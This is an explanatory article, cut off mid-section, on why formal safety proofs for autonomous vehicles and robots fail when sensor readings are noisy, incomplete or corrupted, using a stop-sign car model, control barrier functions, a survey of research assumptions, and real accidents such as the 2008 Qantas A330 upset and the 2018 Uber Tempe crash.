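# Why formal safety guarantees for autonomous systems break down under partial observability and sensor corruption

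## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated model never enters a stated set of unsafe states, or that it avoids them with at least a stated probability. Researchers seek such proofs for autonomous systems, such as cars, drones, trains and robots that choose actions without a person approving each one. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt et al., 2020) lists proofs for adaptive cruise control, quadcopters, the European Train Control System and a proposed aircraft collision avoidance protocol. Such proofs concern the true positions and speeds of the objects in the model, but the deployed machine acts on sensor reports, which can be incomplete, noisy, faulty or forged.

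Formal proof is useful because testing provides only limited evidence of safety. A collision during testing is good evidence that a design is unsafe, but a run of tests without one is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Position and speed vary continuously, and Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that no finite set of tests covers infinitely many situations. Fulton and colleagues add that showing a self-driving car is safe by statistics alone would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and that engineers would have to start again after even a slight change to the software.

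Some faults also appear only when sound parts work together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with three simple parts: a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the car stray from its path, so the safety system slows it down. The lower speed tightens the steering limit, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

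### Models, specifications and proofs

A safety proof for an autonomous system needs a model and a specification. The model is a mathematical description, usually simplified, of the system and its surroundings. It may include equations of motion, the actions open to the controller, and what other vehicles might do. The specification is a precise requirement, such as "the car never passes the stop sign". Verification checks whether the model's runs meet the specification and, if they do not, returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. Synthesis starts from the specification and searches for a control strategy that meets it, or for evidence that none exists.

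A safety specification requires that something bad never happens. Proving that a system meets it doesn't prove liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies "never pass the stop sign". Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. They say the most significant barrier to certification is getting the formal model to agree with the assumptions made earlier in the engineering process.

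### States, observations and beliefs

*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) describes a robot in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from the left, that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The state is the true value of everything in the model that affects what happens next, which here is just the number of the robot's cell. The robot has two actions, a step left and a step right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. An observation is what the sensors and perception software report about the state. In one version of the example, the sensor measures the distance to the left wall but may get the sign wrong, so in cell 4 it returns either 4 or −4. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the history of actions and observations, such as "step left until the reading is 1 or −1, then step right forever".

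That sensor is noisy, but it still determines the robot's position, since 4 and −4 both mean cell 4. A system is partially observable when its observations do not determine its state. Sakçak and colleagues create this condition by removing the sensor and letting the robot start anywhere. This leaves only the belief support, the set of states that the history has not ruled out. It contains all ten cells at the start. One step left removes cell 10, and after nine steps left, only cell 1 remains, so a robot with no sensor can sometimes work out where it is by moving.

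Sensor corruption occurs when a sensor gives readings that the sensor model does not allow, whether because of a fault, interference or an attack. For example, if the model allows only readings of 4 and −4 when the robot is in cell 4, a reading of 7 there is corrupt.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds probabilities to the states and actions. If the wheels slip one time in ten, a step left succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.1. The model is an MDP as long as the policy has access to the true cell number. If the policy has access only to observations, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which also needs an observation model that gives the probability of each observation in each state. With an observation model, the robot can compute a belief, a probability distribution over states given the history of actions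 and observations.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the next cell with probability one half. A detector reports "clear" 90% of the time when the cell is free and 20% of the time when it is blocked. One "clear" lowers the probability of an obstacle to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, and a second, independent "clear" lowers it to just under 5%. The belief support has not changed, because it still contains both possibilities.

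A guarantee can require almost-sure safety, which means avoiding unsafe states forever with probability 1, or quantitative safety, which means avoiding them forever with at least a given probability below 1. A robot that advances after two "clear" reports and otherwise stays put forever will hit the obstacle with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, so it meets a quantitative threshold of 98% but not almost-sure safety. A robot that never moves meets both. In this example it is easy to tell whether some policy meets a given threshold, but in general the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

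### The car and the stop sign

Fulton and colleagues use a deliberately simple model of a car that approaches a stop sign on a straight road. It has six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | position of the car |
| m | position of the stop sign |
| v | speed of the car, never negative |
| A | acceleration when the car speeds up |
| b | deceleration when the car brakes |
| ε | longest time between two control decisions |

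At each decision the controller may brake, with no condition attached. It may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The car then moves according to the laws of motion for at most ε, the controller decides again, and the cycle repeats any number of times. The theorem is that if the car starts with v² ≤ 2b(m − x), then x ≤ m in every state that any run can reach, which means the car never passes the sign.

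The starting condition follows from basic mechanics. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) integrates the equations of motion to show that a car braking at rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The distance left is m − x, so the car can stop in time exactly when v²/2b ≤ m − x, which is the starting condition rearranged.

The acceleration rule applies the same test to a moment in the future. Once the controller has chosen to accelerate, it may not get another chance to act for a time ε. By then the car has covered a further vε + Aε²/2 and its speed has risen to v + Aε. It must still be able to stop from there, so

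(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − Aε²/2).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the rule as Fulton and colleagues write it. The v² term on the right accounts for stopping from the current speed, and the rest accounts for one full cycle of acceleration that nobody can interrupt.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has a stopping distance of 10 metres. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the rule permits acceleration only with at least 11.4 metres left when the controller decides every tenth of a second, or 17.35 metres when it decides every half second. Platzer observes that systems are rarely safe without some bound on reaction time. A model can instead let the controller react at the exact instant when something important happens, but this requires permanent sensing, and Platzer regards models with a clock as closer to real implementations.

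The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves. For the stop-sign car, the invariant is the starting condition, v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Braking preserves it because v² and 2b(m − x) then fall at the same rate, 2bv. Accelerating preserves it because the rule allows acceleration only when there is enough room for a cycle of length ε, and a shorter cycle needs less. Since v² cannot be negative and b is positive, the invariant implies that m − x cannot be negative either, so the car has not passed the sign. By induction, this holds for any number of cycles.

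A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, can carry out these steps. Quesel and colleagues describe one called KeYmaera. It replaces the differential equations with their solutions when those are polynomials in time, then passes the remaining statement about real numbers to an algorithm that can decide whether it is true. Fulton and colleagues use its successor, KeYmaera X.

The result is stronger than any simulation for two reasons. First, the symbols stand for all admissible values, so a single proof covers heavy cars and light ones. Second, the model leaves open which action the controller takes when the rule permits both, so the theorem holds for every controller that follows the rule, whatever else it is designed to do. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the same technique to cover a wide variety of designs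 for an automated car's decision module with one proof, which again centres on a minimal safe distance for one execution cycle. The paper also notes that no controller can guarantee safety from a starting state that already violates the safety constraint. For example, with the brakes assumed above, a car 5 metres from the sign and travelling at 10 metres per second will pass it whatever the software does.

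That freedom in the choice of action makes shields possible. A shield is a component that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Fulton and colleagues describe how to build one from the stop-sign formula for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent may always brake, but the shield lets it accelerate only in states where the inequality holds. Nobody has to prove anything about what the agent has learned, but the shield needs values for x, v and m to evaluate the inequality.

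When a condition in the model fails, the prover discards that run. Quesel and colleagues therefore advise that such conditions should fail only for behaviour that is impossible in the real system. For example, their model of a braking car includes the condition that speed is never negative, because brakes do not push a car backwards. A modeller who excludes something the real car can do still gets a valid proof, but the proof does not cover the excluded behaviour.

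### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a compact account of how a theorem about a model could ever protect anyone. They call a property that holds of the model an abstract guarantee, and a property of the deployed machine in its actual surroundings an operational guarantee. An assumption connects the two:

(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the deployed system satisfies the operational guarantee).

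The model side includes whatever the engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs, while the real side includes weather, lighting, network delays and people. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be able to be true or false, so "the environment behaves reasonably" does not count. The assumption that operating data follow the same distribution as the training data does count, because statistical tests can contradict it.

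The proof for the stop-sign car assumes that the brakes deliver b, the engine delivers no more than A, the controller decides at least once every ε, the car starts with room to stop, and the controller calculates with the true values of x, v and m. These are modelling assumptions, conditions that must hold in the world for a result about the model to apply to the real system. If one fails, the car may still stop in time, by luck or by some margin that nobody calculated, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it to.

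Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind existing verification techniques and claim that all three break down in real autonomous systems.

The first is that a symbolic description of the world's state is available in advance. Models of ground robots typically take the positions of all relevant obstacles as known, at least within some error bound. In a real car, the software is not given m and has to work out from camera images, radar or laser scans that there is a stop sign and where it stands. In the typical vehicle architecture that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe, a perception and localization subsystem does this work and passes its output to planning and control, so a proof about control starts from that output.

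The second assumption is that the designer has a model of how every agent makes decisions, including other drivers and pedestrians. The model does not have to predict which action they will choose, but it must be complete, meaning that it includes everything they might do. The stop sign example avoids this difficulty because a stop sign takes no actions. If the sign were replaced with a cyclist, the proof would require a list of everything the cyclist might do.

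Third, the designer must have equations of motion accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety. The acceleration rule comes from solving these equations, so it depends on their accuracy. If ice halves the braking deceleration b, the stopping distance doubles and the inequality is wrong, even if every position and speed is known exactly.

The three failures call for different remedies. Wrong equations or an incomplete list of behaviours make the model false, which a better model can in principle repair. The first problem remains even with a perfect model, because the system still has to obtain the values the model uses. Fulton and colleagues built a system, FOSSIL, that locates objects in images of the video game *Road Runner* by comparing them with stored templates, then applies safety constraints to the positions it finds. They acknowledge that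 FOSSIL does not ensure that the matching is robust, and that it is difficult even to characterize what it means for a vision system to be correct in general, which leaves a verifier without a specification to check. They still consider it premature to call formal methods hopeless, and propose checking modelling assumptions continually while the system runs.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

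Published guarantees should list the assumptions they depend on. Li and colleagues examined how far they do so in research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control, and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and recovery mechanisms that work during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, marking and paraphrasing passages, attaching labels, and then grouping the labels into broader categories. An assumption could carry several labels, and there were 637 labels in total.

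Of those 637 labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the system was represented and whether the representation was faithful. Another 19.0% concerned external constraints such as the environment, human behaviour and faults, and 18.7% concerned physical matters such as actuators, timing and starting conditions. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, or about 54 labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee labels.

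Some of the papers may have needed no assumption about sensors, so the 8.5% alone does not show that anything is missing. Comparing types of guarantee gives better evidence. Li and colleagues expected perception assumptions to figure prominently behind safety guarantees, because missed obstacles and misread lanes cause unsafe behaviour, but such assumptions made up a smaller share there than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (the existence of a workable plan). They infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. They cite Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an example of stating the assumption explicitly. Yang and Ozay's safety proof for a controller with missing measurements holds only if at most a fixed number of readings go missing in any window of a fixed length, a condition that an engineer can check against a real sensor.

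The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared set of starting states, as the stop-sign theorem does. Li and colleagues don't object to the restriction itself but warn that users may mistake a local result for a global one.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Labelling by hand is subjective, and Li and colleagues double-checked only a sample of 10 to 20%. They acknowledge that they may have put some sensing or perception assumptions under their broadest label, which covers how a paper represents its system. If so, the 8.5% is too low. Their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception. Papers may also have omitted assumptions to meet a page limit, and the engineers who built the systems may know those assumptions well.

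Scope is the survey's most important limit for the question of corrupted sensors. Li and colleagues excluded security research, which studies deliberate attacks, and they counted assumptions about faults and spoofing as external constraints rather than as sensing assumptions. The survey therefore supports the claim that researchers in mainstream control and verification seldom state what they require of their sensors, but it has no data on how carefully specialists in sensor attacks state their assumptions.

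### True states and estimated states

Even a carefully written specification can be ambiguous about what it refers to. Engineers often write requirements for robots in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In the corridor, one such formula is "eventually cell 1". Sakçak and colleagues show that this formula has at least two meanings, and that its symbols alone don't determine which is intended. It can mean that the robot will at some time be in cell 1, or that cell 1 will at some time be among the cells that the robot's history has not ruled out. The meaning depends on what Sakçak and colleagues call the grounding, the rule that connects the symbols to the robot's states, to its actions and observations, or to its estimate.

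The two meanings give different results for the robot without a sensor. If it starts in cell 5, unable to tell where it is, and alternates steps left and right forever, it moves only between cells 4 and 5 and never enters cell 1. Yet the formula about the estimate is true after the first step left, because the belief support is then cells 1 to 9, which includes cell 1.

A proof about a robot's estimates can show that the robot itself meets a safety requirement such as "never cell 1", but only if the belief support always contains the true cell. In that case, if cell 1 never appears in the belief support, the robot never enters cell 1. The belief support contains the true cell by construction in every run that obeys the model of motion and sensing. For the real robot, this is another modelling assumption, and a corrupt reading can make it false.

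The robot's own records also can't always show whether it has met a requirement about true states. Suppose the task is to visit cell 1 at least once, and the robot without a sensor keeps stepping right from the start. It has done the task if it began in cell 1 but not if it began in cell 2, and the log of actions is the same in both cases. Sakçak and colleagues prove that no formula about actions and observations can express this task. They also prove that any task expressible through the estimate is expressible through actions and observations, so using an estimate instead of the raw log does not increase the range of tasks a specification can express.

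The conclusion of the stop-sign theorem, x ≤ m, can be read in the same two ways. If x and m are true positions, it means the car has not passed the sign. If they are values in the car's memory, it means one stored number does not exceed another, which can be true while the car is stopped in the middle of the junction.

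## How does a wrong reading defeat a controller that was proved safe?

The acceleration rule for the stop-sign car refers to the car's true speed and its true distance from the sign, but the software has only measurements of them. If a measurement is wrong, the controller can obey the rule at every decision and still drive past the sign.

### A 5-metre error at the stop sign

Consider a car that brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared, accelerates at A = 2, and goes at most ε = 0.5 seconds between decisions. It is travelling at v = 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. With these numbers the rule becomes

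10(m − x) ≥ 20² + 7 × (0.5 + 20) = 543.5,

so the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 54.35 metres away.

Suppose the sign is 50 metres away but the sensor reports 55. The car needs 40 metres to stop from this speed, so if it braked now it would stop 10 metres short of the sign. The rule forbids acceleration at the true distance but permits it at the reported distance, so the controller accelerates for half a second before braking to a stop.

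| | True value | According to the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the sign at the decision | 50 m | 55 m |
| Distance after half a second of acceleration | 39.75 m | 44.75 m |
| Distance needed to stop from the new speed, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 44.1 m |
| Where the car stops | 4.35 m past the sign | 0.65 m before the sign |

The car crosses the line at about 24 kilometres per hour. Because the error stays at 5 metres, the reported distance shrinks exactly as fast as the car's speed implies, so nothing in the readings looks wrong.

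Every step of the proof remains valid. The theorem covers a controller that accelerates only when the inequality holds for m − x, but this car accelerated because the inequality held for m − x + 5. The guarantee stops applying when the invariant, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), becomes false. Before the decision, the left side is 400 and the right side is 500. Half a second later they are 441 and 397.5, so the invariant is false, but the software calculates 447.5 for the right side and evaluates the invariant as true.

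At that moment the car is still almost 40 metres from the sign and has done nothing that the specification forbids, but braking can no longer stop it in time. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) observe in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that this is a basic difference between physical systems and pure software. When something goes wrong, a car cannot undo half a second of acceleration the way a program can raise an exception and try again.

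Most errors of this size would do no harm. At a true distance of 70 metres, the rule permits acceleration with or without the extra 5 metres, and at 45 metres it forbids acceleration either way. The 5-metre error changes the decision only when the true distance is between 49.35 and 54.35 metres, a range so narrow that a test drive could easily miss it. At 54 metres, even a 35-centimetre error would change the decision.

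Speed errors have the same effect. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second but the speedometer shows 19, the rule requires only 49.75 metres. A car 50 metres from the sign, with a perfect distance reading, would then accelerate and stop 4.35 metres past it.

### Adding a margin for bounded error

The repair is simple if engineers know how large the errors can be. Write d for the reported distance and s for the reported speed, and suppose that the distance is never wrong by more than δ and the speed never by more than σ. The true distance is then at least d − δ and the true speed at most s + σ. The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the distance falls and as the speed rises, so these two values together are the worst case. The repaired rule permits acceleration only if

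2b(d − δ) ≥ (s + σ)² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2ε(s + σ)).

Whenever this inequality holds, the original one holds for any true values within the bounds. The original theorem then applies, with its proof unchanged, as long as the car actually starts with enough room to stop.

With bounds of 5 metres and 1 metre per second, the controller treats a reported speed of 20 as 21. The worst-case distance must then be at least 59.15 metres, so the sensor must report at least 64.15. In the example it reports 55, so the car brakes and stops safely.

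Mitsch and Platzer's modelling language can express such errors with a statement that picks an arbitrary value from an interval around a given number. A proof about a model that contains this statement must cover every value in the interval. The interval's size appears in the theorem, so an engineer can compare it with the sensor's actual performance.

The margin makes the car more cautious even when its sensors are accurate. With perfect readings, a car at 20 metres per second must now brake between 64.15 and 54.35 metres from the sign, although accelerating there would be safe. The effect is greater when the sensors underestimate distance and overestimate speed. If a car is 69 metres away at 19 metres per second, its sensors may read 64 metres and 20 metres per second, and the repaired rule then forbids it to accelerate. With exact readings, it could have accelerated until it was 49.75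 metres away.

The effect is most obvious at low speed. The original rule lets a stationary car move forward if the sign is at least 35 centimetres away. The repaired rule requires a reported distance of at least 6.15 metres, at which point the true distance may be more than 11 metres. If the margin were large enough, the car would never get near the junction.

The bound also has to hold at every decision. At two decisions per second, a sensor that stays within its bound 99.9% of the time breaks it about once every eight minutes on average. Many of those errors would come when the car is nowhere near a sign, but the theorem applies only if the bound holds then too.

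### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

The stop-sign car has one dimension and two actions. For robots that steer, balance or fly, many researchers use control barrier functions, which turn an invariant into a limit on each action. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) calls them the framework of choice for enforcing safety in robots, vehicles and satellites, and notes that most versions assume the controller has the true state.

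A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the number is zero or more exactly when the state is in the safe set. For the stop-sign car, h = 2b(m − x) − v² works, since it measures how much room the invariant has left. The controller must then choose an action u that satisfies

p(x) + q(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here x is the whole state. The term p(x) is the rate at which h would change with no control action, q(x)u is what the action u adds to that rate, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. A safety filter replaces the action proposed by an ordinary controller with the nearest action that meets the condition.

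A wrong reading corrupts this calculation too. For the stop-sign car, u is the acceleration, p is −2bv and q is −2v. If α(h) is simply h, a car 50 metres from the sign at 20 metres per second must brake at at least 2.5 metres per second squared. If the reported distance is 55 metres, the filter accepts 1.25, half the required braking.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition. Suppose the estimated state x̂ is never further than r from the true state. Suppose also that p, α(h) and q change by at most K₁, K₂ and K₃ for each unit of distance between two states. At the true state, each of the three can then be worse than the estimate suggests by at most r times its constant. Subtracting all three allowances gives

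p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − r(K₁ + K₂ + K₃|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Any action that satisfies this inequality at the estimate satisfies the original condition at the true state. Dean and colleagues prove that a suitably smooth controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the true state in the safe set. When r is zero, the inequality reduces to the original condition. The |u| term penalises strong actions because a wrong estimate may make an action's effect differ from the intended one, and the difference grows with the action's strength.

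The theorem is of limited use under partial observability because Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, and that the software's only error comes from estimating that state imperfectly. This assumption holds for a camera image in which the stop sign is visible but hard to locate precisely, but it fails when a van hides a pedestrian, because the same image could come from a street with no pedestrian.

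The margin can also become too large for any action to satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues calculate the largest tolerable error. It is the larger of two ratios:

|q(x̂)| / K₃  and  (p(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (K₁ + K₂).

If r is below the first threshold, the controller has enough influence over h to outweigh the uncertainty about its own effect. If r is below the second, the system is safe enough without any action. If r exceeds both, no action meets the condition. A barrier function that works with perfect readings may therefore fail to be measurement-robust.

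Engineers often deal with this by adding a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the inequality for a large penalty. The filter then always produces an action, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed controller may not enforce the safety constraint. The filter uses the slack just when the error is too large for the stricter controller to find a safe action.

Dean and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must keep its pitch angle within limits. In one test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch. From the same starting point, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The outcome was the same in another test, where a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a camera.

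These runs illustrate the method well but are weak evidence for the guarantee. In the camera test, the controller assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error was 0.201. The theorem therefore didn't strictly cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants in the condition from slopes between grid points, a method that can miss steeper slopes between those points.

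### Less caution, or weaker guarantees

Later researchers have looked for ways to allow for error without ruling out so many useful actions. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides the existing methods into two groups. Point-based methods, including that of Dean and colleagues, check the condition at the estimated state and subtract a margin. Set-based methods look for a single action that is safe in every state the system might actually be in.

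A set-based method can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. A robot slightly to one side of the obstacle's centre should pass on that side. When the position error is large enough that the robot could be on either side, neither turn is safe in every case, so the robot slows down or stops. Point-based methods avoid this problem but can allow collisions as the error grows.

The robust control barrier function of Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada is a point-based method. Rober and colleagues point out that, unlike Dean and colleagues' version, it can be built from an existing barrier function. However, it has two settings that engineers must choose by hand and that do not adapt to the size of the error. A later variant adjusts them automatically, but beyond a certain error it guarantees only that the system stays inside an enlarged safe set. Under such a guarantee, the stop-sign car could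 pass the sign, but by no more than a stated distance.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise, the drift-measurement-robust filter. It uses the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the action, but calculates the action's effect from the estimate alone. This avoids the conflict between left and right, but the calculated effect can be wrong. After choosing an action, the software can therefore run a further calculation to certify it, which succeeds if the remaining margin is large enough. They also train a neural network to imitate this filter with less caution and less computation, but the network has no formal guarantee.

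The simulations covered 1,000 quadrotor flights past an obstacle for each method. Each flight had a constant error drawn at random from within the stated bound.

| Method | Unsafe flights, error setting 0.10 | Unsafe flights, error setting 0.30 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, smaller fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, larger fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
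| Robust, automatic margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based (Duality) | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Neural version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The table supports the claim that a margin suited to small errors can fail badly with larger ones, but gives less support to the complaint that set-based methods are too cautious. The set-based filter had no unsafe flights, and only 2% of its flights ran out of time at the larger error setting. Its main drawback here was computing time. Set-based methods were much more noticeably cautious in a simpler simulation of a robot moving in two dimensions, where they often ran out of time or took long routes to the goal.

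Dean and colleagues' condition allows actions of any size, but real brakes and motors have limits. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for these limits by predicting where a backup controller would take the system over a fixed period. The method subtracts an allowance for estimation error from the barrier value at each point of the prediction and requires the result to stay at or above zero. As long as the estimate meets this requirement, the true state is in the original safe set.

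### When the error exceeds the bound

All of these guarantees depend on a bound on the sensor error, and a larger error can still defeat the repaired stop-sign controller. If the sensor reports 65 metres when the true distance is 50, the reading passes the 64.15-metre test. The car then accelerates for half a second and stops 4.35 metres past the sign, as it did with the original controller.

In this simple model, the damage grows gradually with the error. The controller keeps the car slow enough to stop within the true distance to the sign plus the part of the error that the margin doesn't cover. If the speed readings are exact, the error is 15 metres and the margin is 5 metres, the car can pass the sign by at most 10 metres. Whether 10 metres matters depends on what lies beyond the sign. In a system with more complicated dynamics, the consequences may not grow in proportion to the error.

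The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when errors exceed the declared bounds, because the researchers usually kept them within those bounds. Rober and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, whose internal position estimate fell behind its true position by up to 18% of the distance travelled. They added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the neural filter. Ten runs are too few to estimate a collision rate, but the recorded paths show clearly why the ordinary filter failed. But the researchers had measured the drift in advance and set the neural filter's error bound to cover both the drift and the added error. An engineer who doesn't know what errors to expect couldn't set the bound this way.

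### False values in real accidents

In the following accidents, as with the stop-sign car, software that worked as designed took a harmful action, or failed to take a protective one, because a value it used was false. None of the systems in these accidents had been formally proved safe end to end, so the accidents aren't examples of failed proofs.

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the misread value was the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle is too large. A flight-control function that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down in response to a false reading. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors. Fulton and colleagues cite these crashes for a different reason, to warn against assuming that a system keeps its safety properties after even a small modification.

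Comparing sensors helps, but it relies on assumptions of its own. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet with three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, for many flight measurements, and it sent the false angles as valid data. Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the cause to a gap in how the flight computers filtered these values.

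For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single faulty unit can hardly affect. ATSB explains why Airbus had treated the angle of attack differently. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, so a sideways slip could make both wrong in the same way, and the median would then favour them over the correct value from sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with extra protection against spikes:

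- If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If any sensor's deviation lasted more than 1 second, the computers rejected the data from its unit for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing it with the median or limiting how far it could jump.

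The last step is safe only if, after 1.2 seconds, either the fault has passed or the computers have rejected the unit. Two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart broke this assumption. The first triggered the waiting period but was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present when the waiting period ended.

At that instant sensor 1 showed 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 showed 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded to what looked like a dangerously high angle, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose-down movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

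The aircraft also had redundant computers, which detected a problem. Each had two channels that checked each other's calculations. Because the channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times, they calculated different elevator positions, and another computer took over. Further spikes caused a second, milder pitch-down while the new computer was in control, less than three minutes after the first. A spare computer does not protect against a false input if it processes the same data in the same way.

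The ATSB found that the pitch-down commands were consistent with the system's design. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the weakness. Airbus had considered whether two units might fail together and judged it extremely improbable, but this accident needed only one faulty unit. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so the weakness was still within the probability that the certification rules allowed for an effect of this severity.

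Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the filtering. The manufacturer of the air data unit changed the unit's self-test to make such faults easier to detect. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes, so the main protection is that the computers can now tolerate them.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at 39 miles per hour struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the system recorded no sensor failures. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour, almost the same speed as the stop-sign car. Even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 41 metres.

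The classification went wrong. The software first labelled the woman a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact the label changed several more times, and at 2.6 seconds it became a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it expected a vehicle in the next lane to continue along that lane. None of these predictions put her in the car's path, although her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road.

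The prediction method relied on an object keeping one label long enough for the software to work out its movement. It also handled people crossing away from a crosswalk poorly. The software might predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had also designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because of concern about false alarms, and not to brake at full strength if that would only make a collision less severe. The human operator was supposed to take over, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so the unstable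 labels were one of several causes.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. It also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking available during automated driving and put a second operator in each test vehicle. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told NTSB the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, but this was Uber's own assessment of a crash it already knew about.

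A margin like the one for the stop-sign car would not have been enough in Tempe, because engineers can subtract 5 metres from a distance but can't correct the label "vehicle" on a person that way. A designer could instead use the set-based approach and make the car safe for every label the object might have, but the car would then brake for many objects that were never going to enter its path.

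## Why can no algorithm decide in general whether a safe enough plan exists?

A self-driving car would brake for fewer harmless objects if it weighted each object's possible labels by probability and was allowed a small, stated risk. Its engineers would then want an algorithm that takes a model of the car, its sensors and the street, and determines whether any policy keeps the risk that low. No algorithm can do this for every model, even if the models are finite and all their probabilities are correct.

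### The exact question

Given a finite POMDP, a set of unsafe states and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the problem is to decide whether some policy, with no limit on its memory, avoids the unsafe states forever with probability at least λ. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input, but many individual cases are easy, such as when a robot can stay in a safe cell.

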